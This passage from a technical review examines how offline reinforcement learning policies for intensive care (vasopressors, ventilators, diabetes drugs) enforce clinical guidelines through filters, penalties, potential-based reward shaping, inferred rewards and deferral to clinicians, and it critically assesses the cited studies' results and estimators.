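The simplest way to enforce a rule is to train a policy without it, then remove the forbidden treatments and rescale the remaining probabilities:

filtered π(a | s) = π(a | s) / (total probability of the allowed treatments in s)

This filter removes sharp dose increases, which make up 8% of the choices of a policy that perfectly imitates the clinicians in the small example. The filtered policy holds the dose for 54.3% of patients, raises it slightly for 43.5% and adds the second drug for 2.2%. Its expected survival is 0.728, down from 0.735 before filtering. A filter like this needs no retraining, so a hospital can update it when the guideline changes. But if the original policy gives all its probability to forbidden treatments, the filter has nothing left to rescale and the system needs a fallback.

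A filter can also apply during training, as the threshold in batch-constrained Q-learning does. The equation for Q-values then uses the highest value among only the allowed treatments.

The two filters can lead to different policies because a rule about one decision also affects the value of earlier ones. Suppose four hours before the small example, the policy could start a vasopressor, which leads to the state in the example, or give fluid, which leads to another state with expected survival of 0.78. The support threshold still bars the second drug.

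| Where the filter applies | Estimated value of starting the vasopressor | First choice | Expected survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning | 0.8125 | Vasopressor | 0.75 |
| During learning | 0.75 | Fluid | 0.78 |

With the late filter, the policy starts the vasopressor on the assumption that it can raise the dose sharply later, which the filter then blocks. Both policies follow the rule at every step, but if the estimates are right, three more patients in every 100 die under the late filter.

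Nambiar and colleagues used a late filter and proved a limit on how much reward it can lose. The limit grows with the product of the probability that the unfiltered policy would break a rule, the range of possible rewards, and 1/(1 − γ), so a filter that seldom has to intervene can lose little. But suppose a stay earns 1 for survival and 0 for death, with γ = 0.99. The limit is then 100 times the probability of breaking a rule, so at a probability of 1% or more it is no lower than the largest possible loss and guarantees nothing.

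### Limiting violations on average

A constrained objective tolerates some violations. The policy maximizes its expected return, subject to a limit on the expected cost of its violations:

maximize E[Σ γᵗ × rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ × cₜ] ≤ κ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t and κ is the limit. The cost cₜ could be 1 if the treatment breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't, or it could depend on how serious the violation is. With κ = 0, every violation with a cost above zero is forbidden. In the small example, with κ = 0.05 and the second drug still barred, the best policy raises the dose sharply for 5% of patients and slightly for the rest, for an expected survival of 0.753. It picks the 5% at random, as in baseline bootstrapping, whereas a clinician might have reasons for choosing particular patients.

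The limit also applies to an expected value, which researchers must estimate from the records. A filter doesn't need this estimate because it checks each recommendation as the policy makes it.

A fixed penalty for each violation is easier to train with but harder to control. In the small example, the sharp increase is the best choice for everyone if the penalty is below 0.0625 and for no one if it is above. Den Hengst's thesis compares penalties with filters outside medicine, using a program that planned a company's hiring and dismissals, with some dismissals forbidden. In one task, the program broke the rules in 6.9% of decisions when unrestricted, in 0.3% with a large penalty, and in none with a filter that removed the forbidden choices. Its scores were 0.92, 0.87 and 0.74, respectively. On a second task, the penalty and the filter scored about the same.

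### What the ventilator rules changed

Den Hengst's team based their design on VentAI, the ventilator policy that Peine, Hallawa and colleagues published in 2021 in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*. The team used 10,581 periods of ventilation from MIMIC-III, each lasting at least 24 hours, and left out patients whose clinicians had withdrawn treatment. The records contained 165,275 decisions in four-hour steps. A clustering algorithm sorted the patients into 650 states, and the outcome was survival to 90 days. The team repeated the whole experiment on 20 random divisions of the data.

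They compared imitation with two kinds of learned policy. The deterministic policy always chose the setting with the highest Q-value, while the randomized one chose settings with higher Q-values more often. They trained each learned policy without rules, with the late filter, and with the filter in the value update. Imitation could use only the late filter.

The thesis charts 28,261 test decisions by clinicians and by two versions of the deterministic policy. The percentages here are calculated from those charts, using the settings the filter actually allowed.

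| Policy | Tidal volume allowed | Oxygen and PEEP allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 81% | 66% |
| Learned without rules | 82% | 71% |
| Learned with the filter in the value update | 100% | 100% |

Clinicians satisfied both parts of the rule in between 48% and 66% of decisions. The rest were not necessarily unsafe. The filter excluded one combination that the written rule allows, about 50% oxygen with a PEEP of 5 to 7, which made up 20% of all clinicians' decisions. Counting it as allowed would raise the 66% to 86%. The hospital also collected these data while it was still adopting the guideline, so some clinicians may not yet have been trying to follow it.

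Imitation without a filter broke the rules about as often as the clinicians it copied. The late filter improved compliance but didn't make it complete, because in some states the original policy gave no probability to any allowed setting. In those states, the team fell back on unfiltered imitation, which could break the rules. Only the filter in the value update produced policies that always complied.

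The compliant policy still made unsafe choices. The rule has no lower limit on tidal volume, and the policy chose less than 2.5 ml/kg 512 times, compared with twice for clinicians. Much of such a small breath would never reach the parts of the lung that exchange gas. The policy without rules chose such volumes 502 times, so the rule neither caused nor prevented the problem. A support threshold probably would have prevented it, because clinicians hardly ever chose such a setting.

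Den Hengst and colleagues describe the gain in safety as coming "at limited cost to estimated reward". Fitted Q-evaluation scored the compliant deterministic policy slightly below the unrestricted one and well above the clinicians. It also scored the filter in the value update significantly higher than the late filter, as expected from the argument about future treatments.

The evidence that patients would benefit is weak, though. The deterministic policies agreed with clinicians so rarely that their effective sample size was close to zero. For two of the three versions, the team could not calculate a reweighted estimate. The doubly robust estimates for these versions relied entirely on fitted Q-evaluation, so they aren't an independent check on it.

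The randomized policies had larger effective sample sizes. Reweighting showed no significant difference between them and the clinicians, while the doubly robust method scored them significantly lower, with or without rules. The doubly robust method also scored unfiltered imitation significantly lower than the clinicians being imitated, which suggests that the clustering or the estimator introduced errors. The study shows that the filter can enforce a rule, but it does not show that enforcing the rule would save lives.

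The shaped reward had no positive effect. It gave credit when a patient moved toward the four targets: an oxygen saturation of at least 88%, a blood pH between 7.2 and 7.5, at most 35 breaths per minute, and a plateau pressure in the lungs of at most 30 cmH₂O. The team tried several weights for this credit, which generally lowered the estimated return, and the largest weight lowered it sharply. Patients in the records already met 97.8% of the targets on average, so the policy could learn little from the extra credit.

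### Diabetes rules that clinicians already follow

Nambiar's team used data from 1.3 million clinic visits by 71,863 patients in Singapore. At each visit, the policy chose among 13 options, such as leaving treatment unchanged or starting a particular class of drug. It earned 1 point if long-term blood sugar was on target at the next visit, and lost 2 points for severe low blood sugar and 4 for a complication or death.

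Clinicians followed each of the four rules at least 98% of the time. The table gives each policy's compliance with the rule it followed least often, and its estimated value with and without a late filter.

| Policy | Lowest compliance | Value without filter | Value with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 98.1% | −6.74 | – |
| Conservative Q-learning | 98.7% | 3.65 | 3.70 |
| Conservative, rebalanced data | 93.1% | 5.72 | 4.67 |
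| Double Q-learning | 88.1% | −3.06 | −0.19 |

Conservative Q-learning stayed close to clinicians' choices, which rarely broke the rules, so the filter rarely affected its recommendations. Double Q-learning, which isn't constrained to stay close to clinicians' choices, agreed with them at only 1.5% of visits and broke the rules more often.

In the rebalanced version, Nambiar's team deliberately weakened the restraint by resampling the training data so that every option appeared equally often, which made some rare treatments more than 700 times as common as before. Clinicians had left treatment unchanged at 51% of the visits where blood sugar was above target, and the team suspected that this was often a missed opportunity. After rebalancing, the policy intensified treatment at 76% of the visits where blood sugar was above target, up from 38%, but broke the rule about patients over 70 more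 often.

A bolder policy therefore needs a filter more, but filtering may also lower its score more. The rebalanced policy's drop from 5.72 to 4.67 is large but may be noise, because the team repeated each experiment only three times and the policy's filtered scores had a standard deviation of 1.7.

The same study trained policies for sepsis without guideline rules. On a scale from −1 to +1, conservative Q-learning had an estimated value of 0.175, compared with 0.095 for clinicians.

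### Limits on sudden changes

A rule against sharp dose increases depends on the previous dose. If the state contains only the patient's current measurements, a policy can recommend a low dose at one step and a very high one at the next, because the state doesn't include the earlier dose. Jia and colleagues (2020) worked on this problem for vasopressors in sepsis, and den Hengst's thesis describes their method as one for time-dependent constraints.

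*Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) measured how often vasopressor doses change suddenly by a large amount. Typical doses are 0.1 to 0.2 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Clinicians changed the dose by more than 0.75 between two steps in 2.45% of cases, and a policy trained without constraints did so in 21%. Sudden changes can cause dangerous swings in blood pressure, but clinicians may have made some of theirs because a patient's pressure had just collapsed.

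A filter can also limit each new setting to those near the current one. *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (2024) does this for ventilators by arranging PEEP and oxygen levels in a grid and letting the policy move only to nearby squares. The policy may recommend taking a patient off the ventilator only from certain squares. A filter like this limits how much a single bad recommendation can change the settings, although several steps in the same direction can still add up to a large change.

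### Constraints inferred from clinicians' behavior

Fang and colleagues argue that hand-written limits ignore differences between patients, and infer the limits from the records instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a model on recorded stays to predict the next treatment and the patient's next state.
2. Ask the model for an unrealistically high total reward, and treat the simulated stays it produces as unsafe.
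3. Train a second model to give recorded stays a low cost and the simulated ones a high cost.
4. Train a policy to maximize reward while keeping the total cost below a limit.

The third step assumes that recorded care was safe, even care that clinicians would now consider a mistake. The inferred limit therefore works more like a restriction to treatments well represented in the data than like a guideline. Fang's team found that mortality rose with the cost, but so did lactate and the severity of organ failure, so the cost may partly measure how sick a patient is.

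On MIMIC-III sepsis patients, the inferred constraint eliminated very high vasopressor doses and sudden changes in dose. The team's hand-written cost function did too, but only because its policy never gave any vasopressor. More generally, a policy can satisfy a limit on dangerous doses by withholding the drug.

The policy with the inferred constraint seems overly conservative given its doses, though Fang's team does not consider it so. It never gave more than 0.11 micrograms per kilogram per minute, near the bottom of the typical range, whereas clinicians gave more than 0.75 in 2.27% of cases. Some of those patients would probably have died sooner on a seventh of the dose.

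Estimates of the policy's value disagree. Among ten policies, it scored best by one method (−3.51) and worst by another (−3.08, where the others ranged from −1.55 to −0.14). Its typical difference from clinicians' vasopressor doses, 1.13, is also hard to reconcile with the doses reported for it. A policy of giving none differed by 0.32, so one that never gave more than 0.11 could differ by at most 0.43 on the same data and scale.

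### When the guideline is wrong for the patient

Enforcing a guideline assumes that it is right for the patient, which there are good reasons to doubt. The ventilation guideline was written for one lung condition, and clinicians later extended it to all ventilated patients. Den Hengst notes that experts still debate the best settings. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* (2024) calls current guidelines "one-size-fits-all" and says clinicians often don't follow them. In *The "respiratory envelope", an aviation-inspired framework for patient tailored mechanical ventilation* (2026), Meuwese, Oppersma and colleagues argue that separate fixed cut-offs don't capture how a patient's condition changes. They propose individual safety zones based on continuous monitoring.

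Recommendations can also conflict. Under the guideline's table, a patient on more oxygen may need a higher PEEP, but raising PEEP can push the plateau pressure above the guideline's limit of 30. If both were hard constraints, a filter might leave no allowed setting. Den Hengst's design avoids this because the pressure limit is only part of the reward, but then no firm rule sets which recommendation matters more.

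Clinicians who depart from a guideline may be careless, or they may have seen something missing from the record. In the small example, clinicians may have chosen a sharp increase only for patients whose blood pressure was dropping fast and who could tolerate the drug. The rule would then prevent the patients most likely to benefit from getting the treatment.

The best reply is that people can inspect a written constraint and correct it. By comparing each rule with the treatments it allows, they can find the missing lower limit on tidal volume, the wrong PEEP range for patients on pure oxygen and the gap in the metformin rule. A hospital can then add a lower limit, split the highest oxygen bin and extend the metformin rule to dose increases. The same faults would be much harder to find in Fang's inferred cost, because it is a neural network with no written thresholds. But people also have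 to inspect the filter as it runs, since den Hengst's written rule gave the correct PEEP range and the filter didn't.

Constraints can also include exceptions. The rule in the small example could allow a sharp increase when mean blood pressure is below 50 mmHg. If 4 of the 16 patients met that condition, the policy would have to estimate the treatment's value from those four cases, as it does for the second drug. An exception based on clinical knowledge may still be right, but the records would provide little evidence for or against it.

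## Guidelines and clinicians' judgement in the reward

Researchers can also build a guideline into the reward, so that a policy can still choose a treatment that goes against the guideline but gets a lower reward for it. They add other clinical goals in the same way, because survival alone gives a policy little to learn from.

### What survival leaves out

Survival is the outcome patients care about most, but it is known late and is a poor guide to individual decisions. *IntelliLung* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined the records of 12,572 ventilated patients, covering about 1.25 million hours of ventilation. If decisions were made hourly and survival were the only reward, each patient would provide one reward for about 100 decisions on average.

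Most of those decisions change the chance of survival only slightly, if at all. If the true survival rate were 75% with one dose and 77% with another, even a randomized trial would need about 7,100 patients on each dose to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Survival also depends on the original illness, the patient's other conditions and luck. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) warn in *MEDR* of "superstitious learning", in which a policy learns to favour a poor treatment because a robust patient survived it, or to avoid a good one because a very sick patient died. A reward based only on survival also scores all survivors the same. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* that survivors can differ greatly in their complications and recovery.

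Researchers therefore add rewards that arrive sooner. Some researchers give credit when measurements enter a target range, as in the pediatric ECMO study. Others reward a fall in a severity score or subtract points for breaching a guideline.

These additions can also skew a policy's treatment choices. A reward for keeping blood pressure in range favours giving vasopressors whether or not they help the patient survive. A reward for a falling SOFA score can penalise giving them, because the traditional score counts the vasopressor dose as a sign of circulatory failure. Raising the dose can therefore worsen the score of a patient who is otherwise unchanged. Komorowski and colleagues rewarded only survival because of this kind of risk.

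### When a penalty changes the choice

In the small example, suppose a support threshold has excluded the second drug and a guideline advises against sharp dose increases. The developer subtracts a penalty from the reward each time the policy chooses such an increase.

| Penalty | Value of a sharp increase | Value of a slight increase | Policy's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8125 | 0.75 | Sharp |
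| 0.05 | 0.7625 | 0.75 | Sharp |
| 0.10 | 0.7125 | 0.75 | Slight |

A penalty smaller than the estimated gain in survival, 0.0625, does not change the policy's choice, and that gain depends on the records. If one more of the 16 patients given a sharp increase had survived, the estimated survival rate for a sharp increase would be 0.875, and the policy would choose the increase despite the penalty of 0.10.

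The size of the penalty is an ethical choice. If the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, a penalty of 0.10 per sharp increase makes ten sharp increases count as much as one death. If the original estimates are right, a developer who chooses this penalty accepts about six more deaths per 100 patients to follow the guideline.

A developer can have good reasons to do this. High doses of vasopressor can cut off blood flow to the fingers and toes, and a reward based on survival doesn't count that harm. The developer may also distrust an estimate based on 16 patients. A penalty for uncertainty should shrink as the number of records grows, but a penalty for harm should stay the same.

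### Potential-based shaping

Sometimes a developer wants to give a policy earlier feedback without changing what it should aim for. Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to do this in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The developer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that look better. Each step from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

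F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A patient whose condition improves earns extra reward at once, and a patient who deteriorates again loses it. Over a stay of T steps, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the last state has a potential of zero, the shaping terms add up to −Φ(first state). Treatment cannot change the patient's starting state, so shaping changes every policy's total reward by the same amount and leaves the ranking of the policies unchanged.

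An ordinary bonus lacks this property. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is too low, and the true probability of survival is 0.70 after a sharp dose increase and 0.75 after a slight one. The sharp increase brings blood pressure into range for 90% of patients, and the slight increase does so for 50%. A bonus of 0.2 for reaching the range raises the expected rewards to 0.70 + 0.18 = 0.88 and 0.75 + 0.10 = 0.85. The policy now chooses the sharp increase, although fewer patients survive it.

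A potential can replace the bonus, with a value of 0.2 when pressure is in range and 0 otherwise, and no discounting. The policy then gains 0.2 when a patient enters the range and loses it when the patient leaves the range or the stay ends. The values remain 0.70 and 0.75, and the policy chooses the slight increase.

The potential must be zero at the end of every stay, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. Otherwise, a stay whose last recorded blood pressure was in range would keep the 0.2, and the shaping would work like the ordinary bonus.

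Potential-based shaping also removes an incentive to prolong treatment. A bonus of 0.1 for every four-hour step in range could add up to 1.8 over a 72-hour stay, more than the reward for survival. If the shaping reward is based on a potential instead, a policy cannot collect more by keeping a patient in a good state for longer or by moving the patient in and out of it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that single steps in such a loop can still earn positive rewards, although the discounted total cannot grow.

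A penalty on sharp increases cannot take this form, because it depends on the treatment rather than on the patient's states before and after it. The theorem also has a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates in full. Any extra reward that is not a difference of potentials makes every originally optimal policy suboptimal in at least one problem, though not necessarily in all. In the small example, a penalty of 0.05 leaves the best choice unchanged, but a penalty of 0.10 changes it.

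*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) shows that the shaped action value is the original one minus Φ(s). The shaped value is therefore no longer a survival rate, and developers must add Φ(s) back to show clinicians a survival estimate. But the values of all treatments in a state shift by the same amount, so shaping works well with designs that keep a policy near clinician behavior. For example, the shift cancels in the divergence-penalty formula when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

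The theorem concerns the best possible policy when action values are exact. Shaping may still improve or worsen a policy trained on limited records. Extra reward doesn't always help, as den Hengst's team found when they rewarded progress toward ventilation targets.

### Rewards for time off the ventilator

Most ventilation studies have to balance survival against measurements that change every hour. Yousuf's team worked with clinicians on a reward for IntelliLung that has three parts, which they add up for each hour of ventilation:

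- a range reward from 0 to 1, which is the weighted share of seven measurements within safe ranges;
- a time penalty of −1;
- a weight multiplied by the patient's ventilator-free days, as a share of a maximum of about 28.

Ventilator-free days, a common outcome in trials, are the days in the first month that a patient spends alive and off the ventilator. The measure therefore combines survival with time on the ventilator.

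The weights in the range reward contain clinical judgements that are easy to miss. Three of the seven measurements concern blood oxygen and together make up half the total weight, while blood pressure makes up one twelfth.

Defining ventilator-free days also involves a judgement. Some researchers give zero to anyone who dies within the month. Yousuf's team instead count the days between leaving the ventilator and death, to distinguish patients who come off the ventilator before dying from those who die while still on it. A patient who leaves the ventilator on day 4 and dies on day 20 has 16 ventilator-free days, which is more than the 8 for a patient who needs the ventilator for 20 days and survives.

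The hourly rewards can also favor longer ventilation. If all seven measurements stay in range, the range reward and the time penalty cancel, leaving only the ventilator-free term. With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, that term adds up to about 21 times its weight over one day of ventilation and 61 times over seven. The total starts to fall only after about a week, although Yousuf and colleagues argue that the term avoids favoring longer ventilation because it shrinks to zero as ventilation approaches the maximum. The time penalty probably prevents this for most patients, because their measurements are not all in range.

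The team tested the design by comparing each patient's average Q-value with their average range reward, and found a correlation of 0.37. Replacing the ventilator-free term with +100 for survival and −100 for death reduced the correlation to 0.04, so the large final reward had overwhelmed the range reward. This is good evidence that the relative sizes of rewards matter, but weaker evidence for using ventilator-free days in particular, since a smaller survival reward might also have preserved the correlation. The correlation between average Q-value and length of ventilation was −0.33 under both designs.

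In the version published in 2026, Yousuf and colleagues selected the reward by multi-objective optimization, which searches for designs that serve several goals at once. This balances the goals more systematically, but people still have to choose them.

### Five reward designs in one simulator

*Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings* (Chang and Kuo, 2026) compared five rewards in a simulator built from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. Each hour, the policy sets the oxygen concentration and the ventilator's breathing rate. The simulator finds the 100 most similar moments in the records and predicts the patient's next state from those in which clinicians chose the same settings.

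The default reward adds points for each of three vital signs in range and subtracts points for abrupt changes and for each hour that passes. The policy earns 10 points if the patient spends six hours in a row meeting guideline criteria for removing the breathing tube, and loses 10 if not. It also loses 10 for choosing settings that no similar patient received. The other four designs each change one part of the default.

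| Change to the default reward | Main effect |
|---|---|
| No penalty for abrupt changes in settings | Little change; one method took 16.3 hours to meet the criteria instead of 16.5 |
| No rewards or penalties for vital signs | Faster; conservative Q-learning took 16.2 hours instead of 17.2 |
| Final reward of ±100 instead of ±10 | Faster for some methods, but more unprecedented settings and fewer patients meeting the criteria |
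| No final reward | More varied settings |

The times are for the sickest patients. Removing the hourly credit for vital signs helped, so more feedback isn't necessarily better. The larger final reward, 100 points, shows the problem of weights again. The penalty for unprecedented settings stayed at 10 points, so it counted for much less, and policies took more risks.

Among the sickest patients, 39% met the criteria under the simulated physician policy, 92% under behavior cloning, which uses no reward, and 95% under the best reinforcement learning policies. Learning from rewards therefore accounts for at most three of the 56 percentage points between the simulated physicians and the best reinforcement learning policies. Behavior cloning probably scored higher than the simulated physicians because it chose the most likely setting each time, while they chose settings at random, in proportion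 to how often real physicians had used them.

The policy can also easily satisfy the criteria in a way that may not help the patient. They require an oxygen saturation of at least 88% on an oxygen concentration of 50% or less, and the policy controls that concentration. It can meet this part of the guideline by turning the oxygen down, as long as the simulated saturation stays at 88% or above. The simulator doesn't measure whether the patient is awake, can cough or has recovered from the illness that required the ventilator.

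### A potential written by a language model

Instead of choosing the measurements and weights by hand, Xu's team had a language model write the reward as computer code. Their system, medR, uses

reward = [γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t)] − λ × (cost of the treatment)

The potential rises as measurements approach healthy values. It gives less weight to old measurements and shrinks as the stay goes on. The last term discourages high doses. The team generated several candidate rewards and selected one by how well it tracked three things in the records: survival with stable organ function, recent measurements, and improvement with little treatment.

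The 1999 guarantee is that shaping preserves the best policy for an existing reward. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that this can still hold when the potentials change over time. But Xu and colleagues deliberately left survival out of medR's reward because they consider it too noisy, so there is no original goal to preserve.

If the final potential is zero, the shaping terms in the total add up to the same amount for every policy. Only the treatment cost differs, so the best policy would be to give no treatment. If the final potential isn't zero, the best policy would be the one that achieves good measurements at the end of the record with as little treatment as possible. Death matters only to the extent that it shows up in those measurements.

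Xu's team argue that the shrinking potential forces the policy to stabilize patients early, but the intermediate potentials cancel, so early improvement adds no reward unless the stay also ends early. The policies probably kept treating patients because the team trained them with methods that keep a policy close to clinicians' choices.

The team tested medR on 7,501 sepsis patients, 2,168 ventilated patients and 857 patients on continuous dialysis. The table gives each policy's estimated value, where higher is better.

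| Policy | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Trained on survival alone | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Trained on hand-written measurement rewards | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Trained on medR (GPT-4 version) | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

These values are scores from a reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, which the team used to put all the policies on one scale. They do not measure deaths. The results therefore show that a policy trained on one language model's definition of good health also scores well on another's. Even on this scale, medR clearly beat the hand-written reward only for ventilation. For sepsis and dialysis, the confidence intervals overlap.

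### Inferring the reward from clinicians' choices

Inverse reinforcement learning avoids writing a reward by hand. Researchers infer one that would explain clinicians' choices, then train a policy to maximize it.

For a single decision, this adds nothing to imitation. A common version assumes that clinicians choose each treatment with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α). In the small example, with α = 0.1, their choices imply values, relative to holding the dose, of −0.02 for a slight increase, −0.18 for a sharp increase and −0.32 for the second drug. These values rank the treatments by how often clinicians chose them, which is the reverse of their ranking by recorded survival. A policy that maximizes this reward holds the dose for everyone, as does a cloned model that outputs the most likely choice.

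When treatment involves several decisions, researchers can limit the reward to clinically meaningful quantities and infer only their weights. Yu and Huang (2023) took this approach in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, using data from 14,012 patients in MIMIC-III. They took four indicators from the international definition of sepsis: SOFA, a shorter version called quick SOFA, blood pressure and lactate. They added the two measurements that a decision-tree model ranked as most important for mortality, which were arterial oxygen pressure and prothrombin time (how long blood takes to clot). The reward depends on how each indicator changes over an hour, and inverse reinforcement learning sets the weights.

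| Indicators in the reward | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|
| SOFA and quick SOFA | 14.5% |
| Blood pressure and lactate | 17.2% |
| All four from the definition | 14.1% |
| Oxygen pressure and clotting time | 14.7% |
| Blood pressure, lactate, oxygen pressure and clotting time | 11.3% |
| All six | 12.2% |
| Clinicians' actual treatment | 14.5% |

The guideline indicators alone gave little or no estimated improvement, and blood pressure with lactate gave the worst result. This fits the warning that a policy can improve familiar measurements without saving lives. But Yu and Huang converted expected returns into mortality with a lookup much like the one Wang's team used for drug recommendations, and both lookups have the same weakness. The 11.3% is also the best of seven results, so chance probably contributed to it.

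A policy that maximizes an inferred reward should treat patients much as clinicians did, because the reward is supposed to explain their choices. But Yu and Huang's policies generally gave 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than clinicians did. Either clinicians fell far short of their own goals or the inferred reward doesn't describe those goals well, and it's impossible to tell which from the records.

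This problem is hard to avoid because many rewards are consistent with the same choices. A reward of zero for everything makes every choice equally good. By the 1999 theorem, adding a difference of potentials to a reward also leaves the best policy unchanged, so we cannot tell from clinicians' choices which version they had in mind.

### The case for generalizing

Even so, an inferred reward could do better than imitation where conditions change. Suppose clinicians raise vasopressor doses to keep blood pressure above 65 mmHg, and a new hospital's patients respond only half as strongly to the drug. A policy that imitates those clinicians would recommend the old doses and leave pressure too low. A policy trained on the blood pressure goal could learn that these patients need more, but only if it had records from the new hospital or a reliable model of how its patients respond.

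It also requires the right kind of reward. Adding a difference of potentials does no harm, since the theorem holds however patients respond. But a reward for giving the usual dose would explain the original choices equally well, and in the new hospital it would lead to the same low blood pressure as cloning. Limiting the reward to patients' conditions, as Yu and Huang did, makes this failure less likely. But the inferred reward will still include clinicians' mistaken goals, such as a higher blood pressure than patients need.

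### Learning from discharge summaries

Tan's team based the reward on clinicians' written judgements of how a hospital stay went instead of their treatment choices, so it doesn't depend on those choices being good. A stay with unusual treatment can rank above one with standard treatment if the patient recovered better.

The team gave discharge summaries from 25,370 intensive care stays to a language model, which scored each stay from 1 to 5. Three clinicians checked 150 of the summaries. On a scale of agreement where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.910 with the clinicians, and the clinicians scored 0.917 with one another. The team then paired stays with different scores and trained a reward so that the better stay would tend to have the higher total:

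P(stay i is better than stay j) = exp(Rᵢ) / [exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)]

R is the sum of a stay's rewards over all its time steps. A stay whose R is 1 higher than another's has a 73% probability of being the better of the two. Pairs with a larger difference in scores counted more, as did summaries that described sepsis treatment clearly.

The scoring scale also involves ethical choices. A patient who dies abruptly, perhaps from something treatable, scores 1, and a patient who dies after a long decline scores 2, to separate avoidable deaths from unavoidable ones. But a policy trained on these scores could also earn a higher score by prolonging a hopeless illness, which many patients would not want.

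The learned reward followed recovery more closely than a reward for survival alone did. It correlated more strongly with days free of organ support (0.48 versus 0.38), though slightly less strongly with death (−0.57 versus −0.64). It also correlated more strongly with where patients went after discharge, but this is partly circular because the language model's input included the discharge destination.

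Tan and colleagues judged the policies by measuring how far each patient's actual doses were from the recommended ones. Patients whose treatment was closer to the new policy had more days free of organ support and recovered from shock faster. Closeness to the new policy was linked with mortality about as strongly as closeness to policies trained on survival.

As with the AI Clinician's dose comparison, patients whose treatment differed from the policy may have been sicker. This would favor policies that recommend low doses. The team adjusted for severity at the start but not for later deterioration. Patients whose treatment was far from the new policy received much more fluid and vasopressor, which fits both this explanation and the team's own, that the policy achieves good results with less treatment. Tan and colleagues say that the associations are not evidence of cause and effect.

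The best evidence that the reward generalizes comes from Amsterdam, where a version of it still tracked recovery in 4,404 patients without being retrained. The team retrained the treatment policies on local data, and their ranking stayed the same, although the associations were weaker. So the judgement of what counts as a good stay carried over to a hospital in another country. This is an advantage over copying doses, but the study did not compare the policies with a cloned one.

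### Training language models toward guidelines

Developers also use guidelines to reward language models that answer clinical questions. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (Bhatt and Zitnik, October 2026) introduced GUIDER, which trains a model to write out its steps through a guideline before answering. Bhatt and Zitnik used a set of cancer cases to measure whether the model's answers were right (accuracy) and whether its steps followed the guideline (adherence).

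| Training | Accuracy | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| Imitating correct answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
| Imitating answers and guideline steps | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| The same, then rewards for both | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| GUIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 |

Training the model to imitate guideline steps raised adherence by 18 points but lowered accuracy by 14. Bhatt and Zitnik give two reasons for the lower accuracy. Several routes through a guideline can lead to the same decision, so a model that imitates only one learns to avoid other valid routes. A route may also end in a test or an eligibility rule, which doesn't by itself answer the question about the patient.

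GUIDER compares the model's steps with several possible routes and uses the reward

reward = A + 0.2 × A × P

A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P measures agreement with the routes. A wrong answer always earns 0, however closely its steps follow the guideline. Adherence only affects the reward for correct answers, so there is no need to choose a penalty that is neither too weak nor too strong. This reward works here because the training data include the correct answer to each question, whereas hospital records don't show which treatment would have been best.

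The measure of agreement counts shared words, so a model can lose credit for describing the right step in different terms. The accuracy score has a more basic limit, because the correct answers come from guidelines.

The liver cancer model HCC-STAR, from July 2026, has the same difficulty with real patients. In *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained it with a reward that combines treatment ranking, the accuracy of survival estimates and checks on intermediate steps such as liver function and tumor stage. On 60 cases, its first choice matched the reference treatment 79.2% of the time, compared with 63.3% for resident physicians and 66.7% for attending physicians. With the model's help, residents improved to 73.0%, but attending physicians fell to 63.2%.

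Cui's team also estimated how long patients would live if they followed the model's advice. Using patients from 12 Chinese hospitals, they put median survival at 51 months, compared with 29 and 32 months under two standard guidelines. When a patient had not received the recommended treatment, the team substituted the survival of a randomly chosen patient who had. This can greatly exaggerate the benefit, because surgeons operate mainly on patients with smaller tumors and healthier livers. If the model recommends surgery for someone too frail to have it, the calculation gives that person the survival of someone fit enough for it. Cui and colleagues say the figures should not be read as causal.

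Agreement with a guideline is a reasonable substitute for evidence of benefit when trials have tested the recommendation in similar patients, as they have for smaller ventilator breaths in acute respiratory distress syndrome. It is weakest for patients the trials left out, who are often the ones clinicians most want advice about. If one of these patients would do better with a treatment outside the guideline, a model will score lower for recommending it.

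## Deferring to the clinician

The designs described so far recommend a treatment for every patient, even when the records contain little evidence for that treatment. A policy can instead defer to the clinician, but this helps only if the clinician treats the deferred patients at least as well as the policy would have.

### Deferring when the benefit is uncertain

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) traces abstention to Chow, who showed in 1970 that a classifier should decline to answer when its risk of error exceeds the penalty for declining. A common version for treatment calculates an interval for the benefit over current care and defers to the clinician if the interval includes zero.

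In the small example, a policy with a relative threshold of 0.1 chooses the sharp dose increase. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals, which work reasonably well for proportions in small samples.

| Choice | Survived | 95% interval for survival |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the dose | 70 of 100 | 0.60 to 0.78 |
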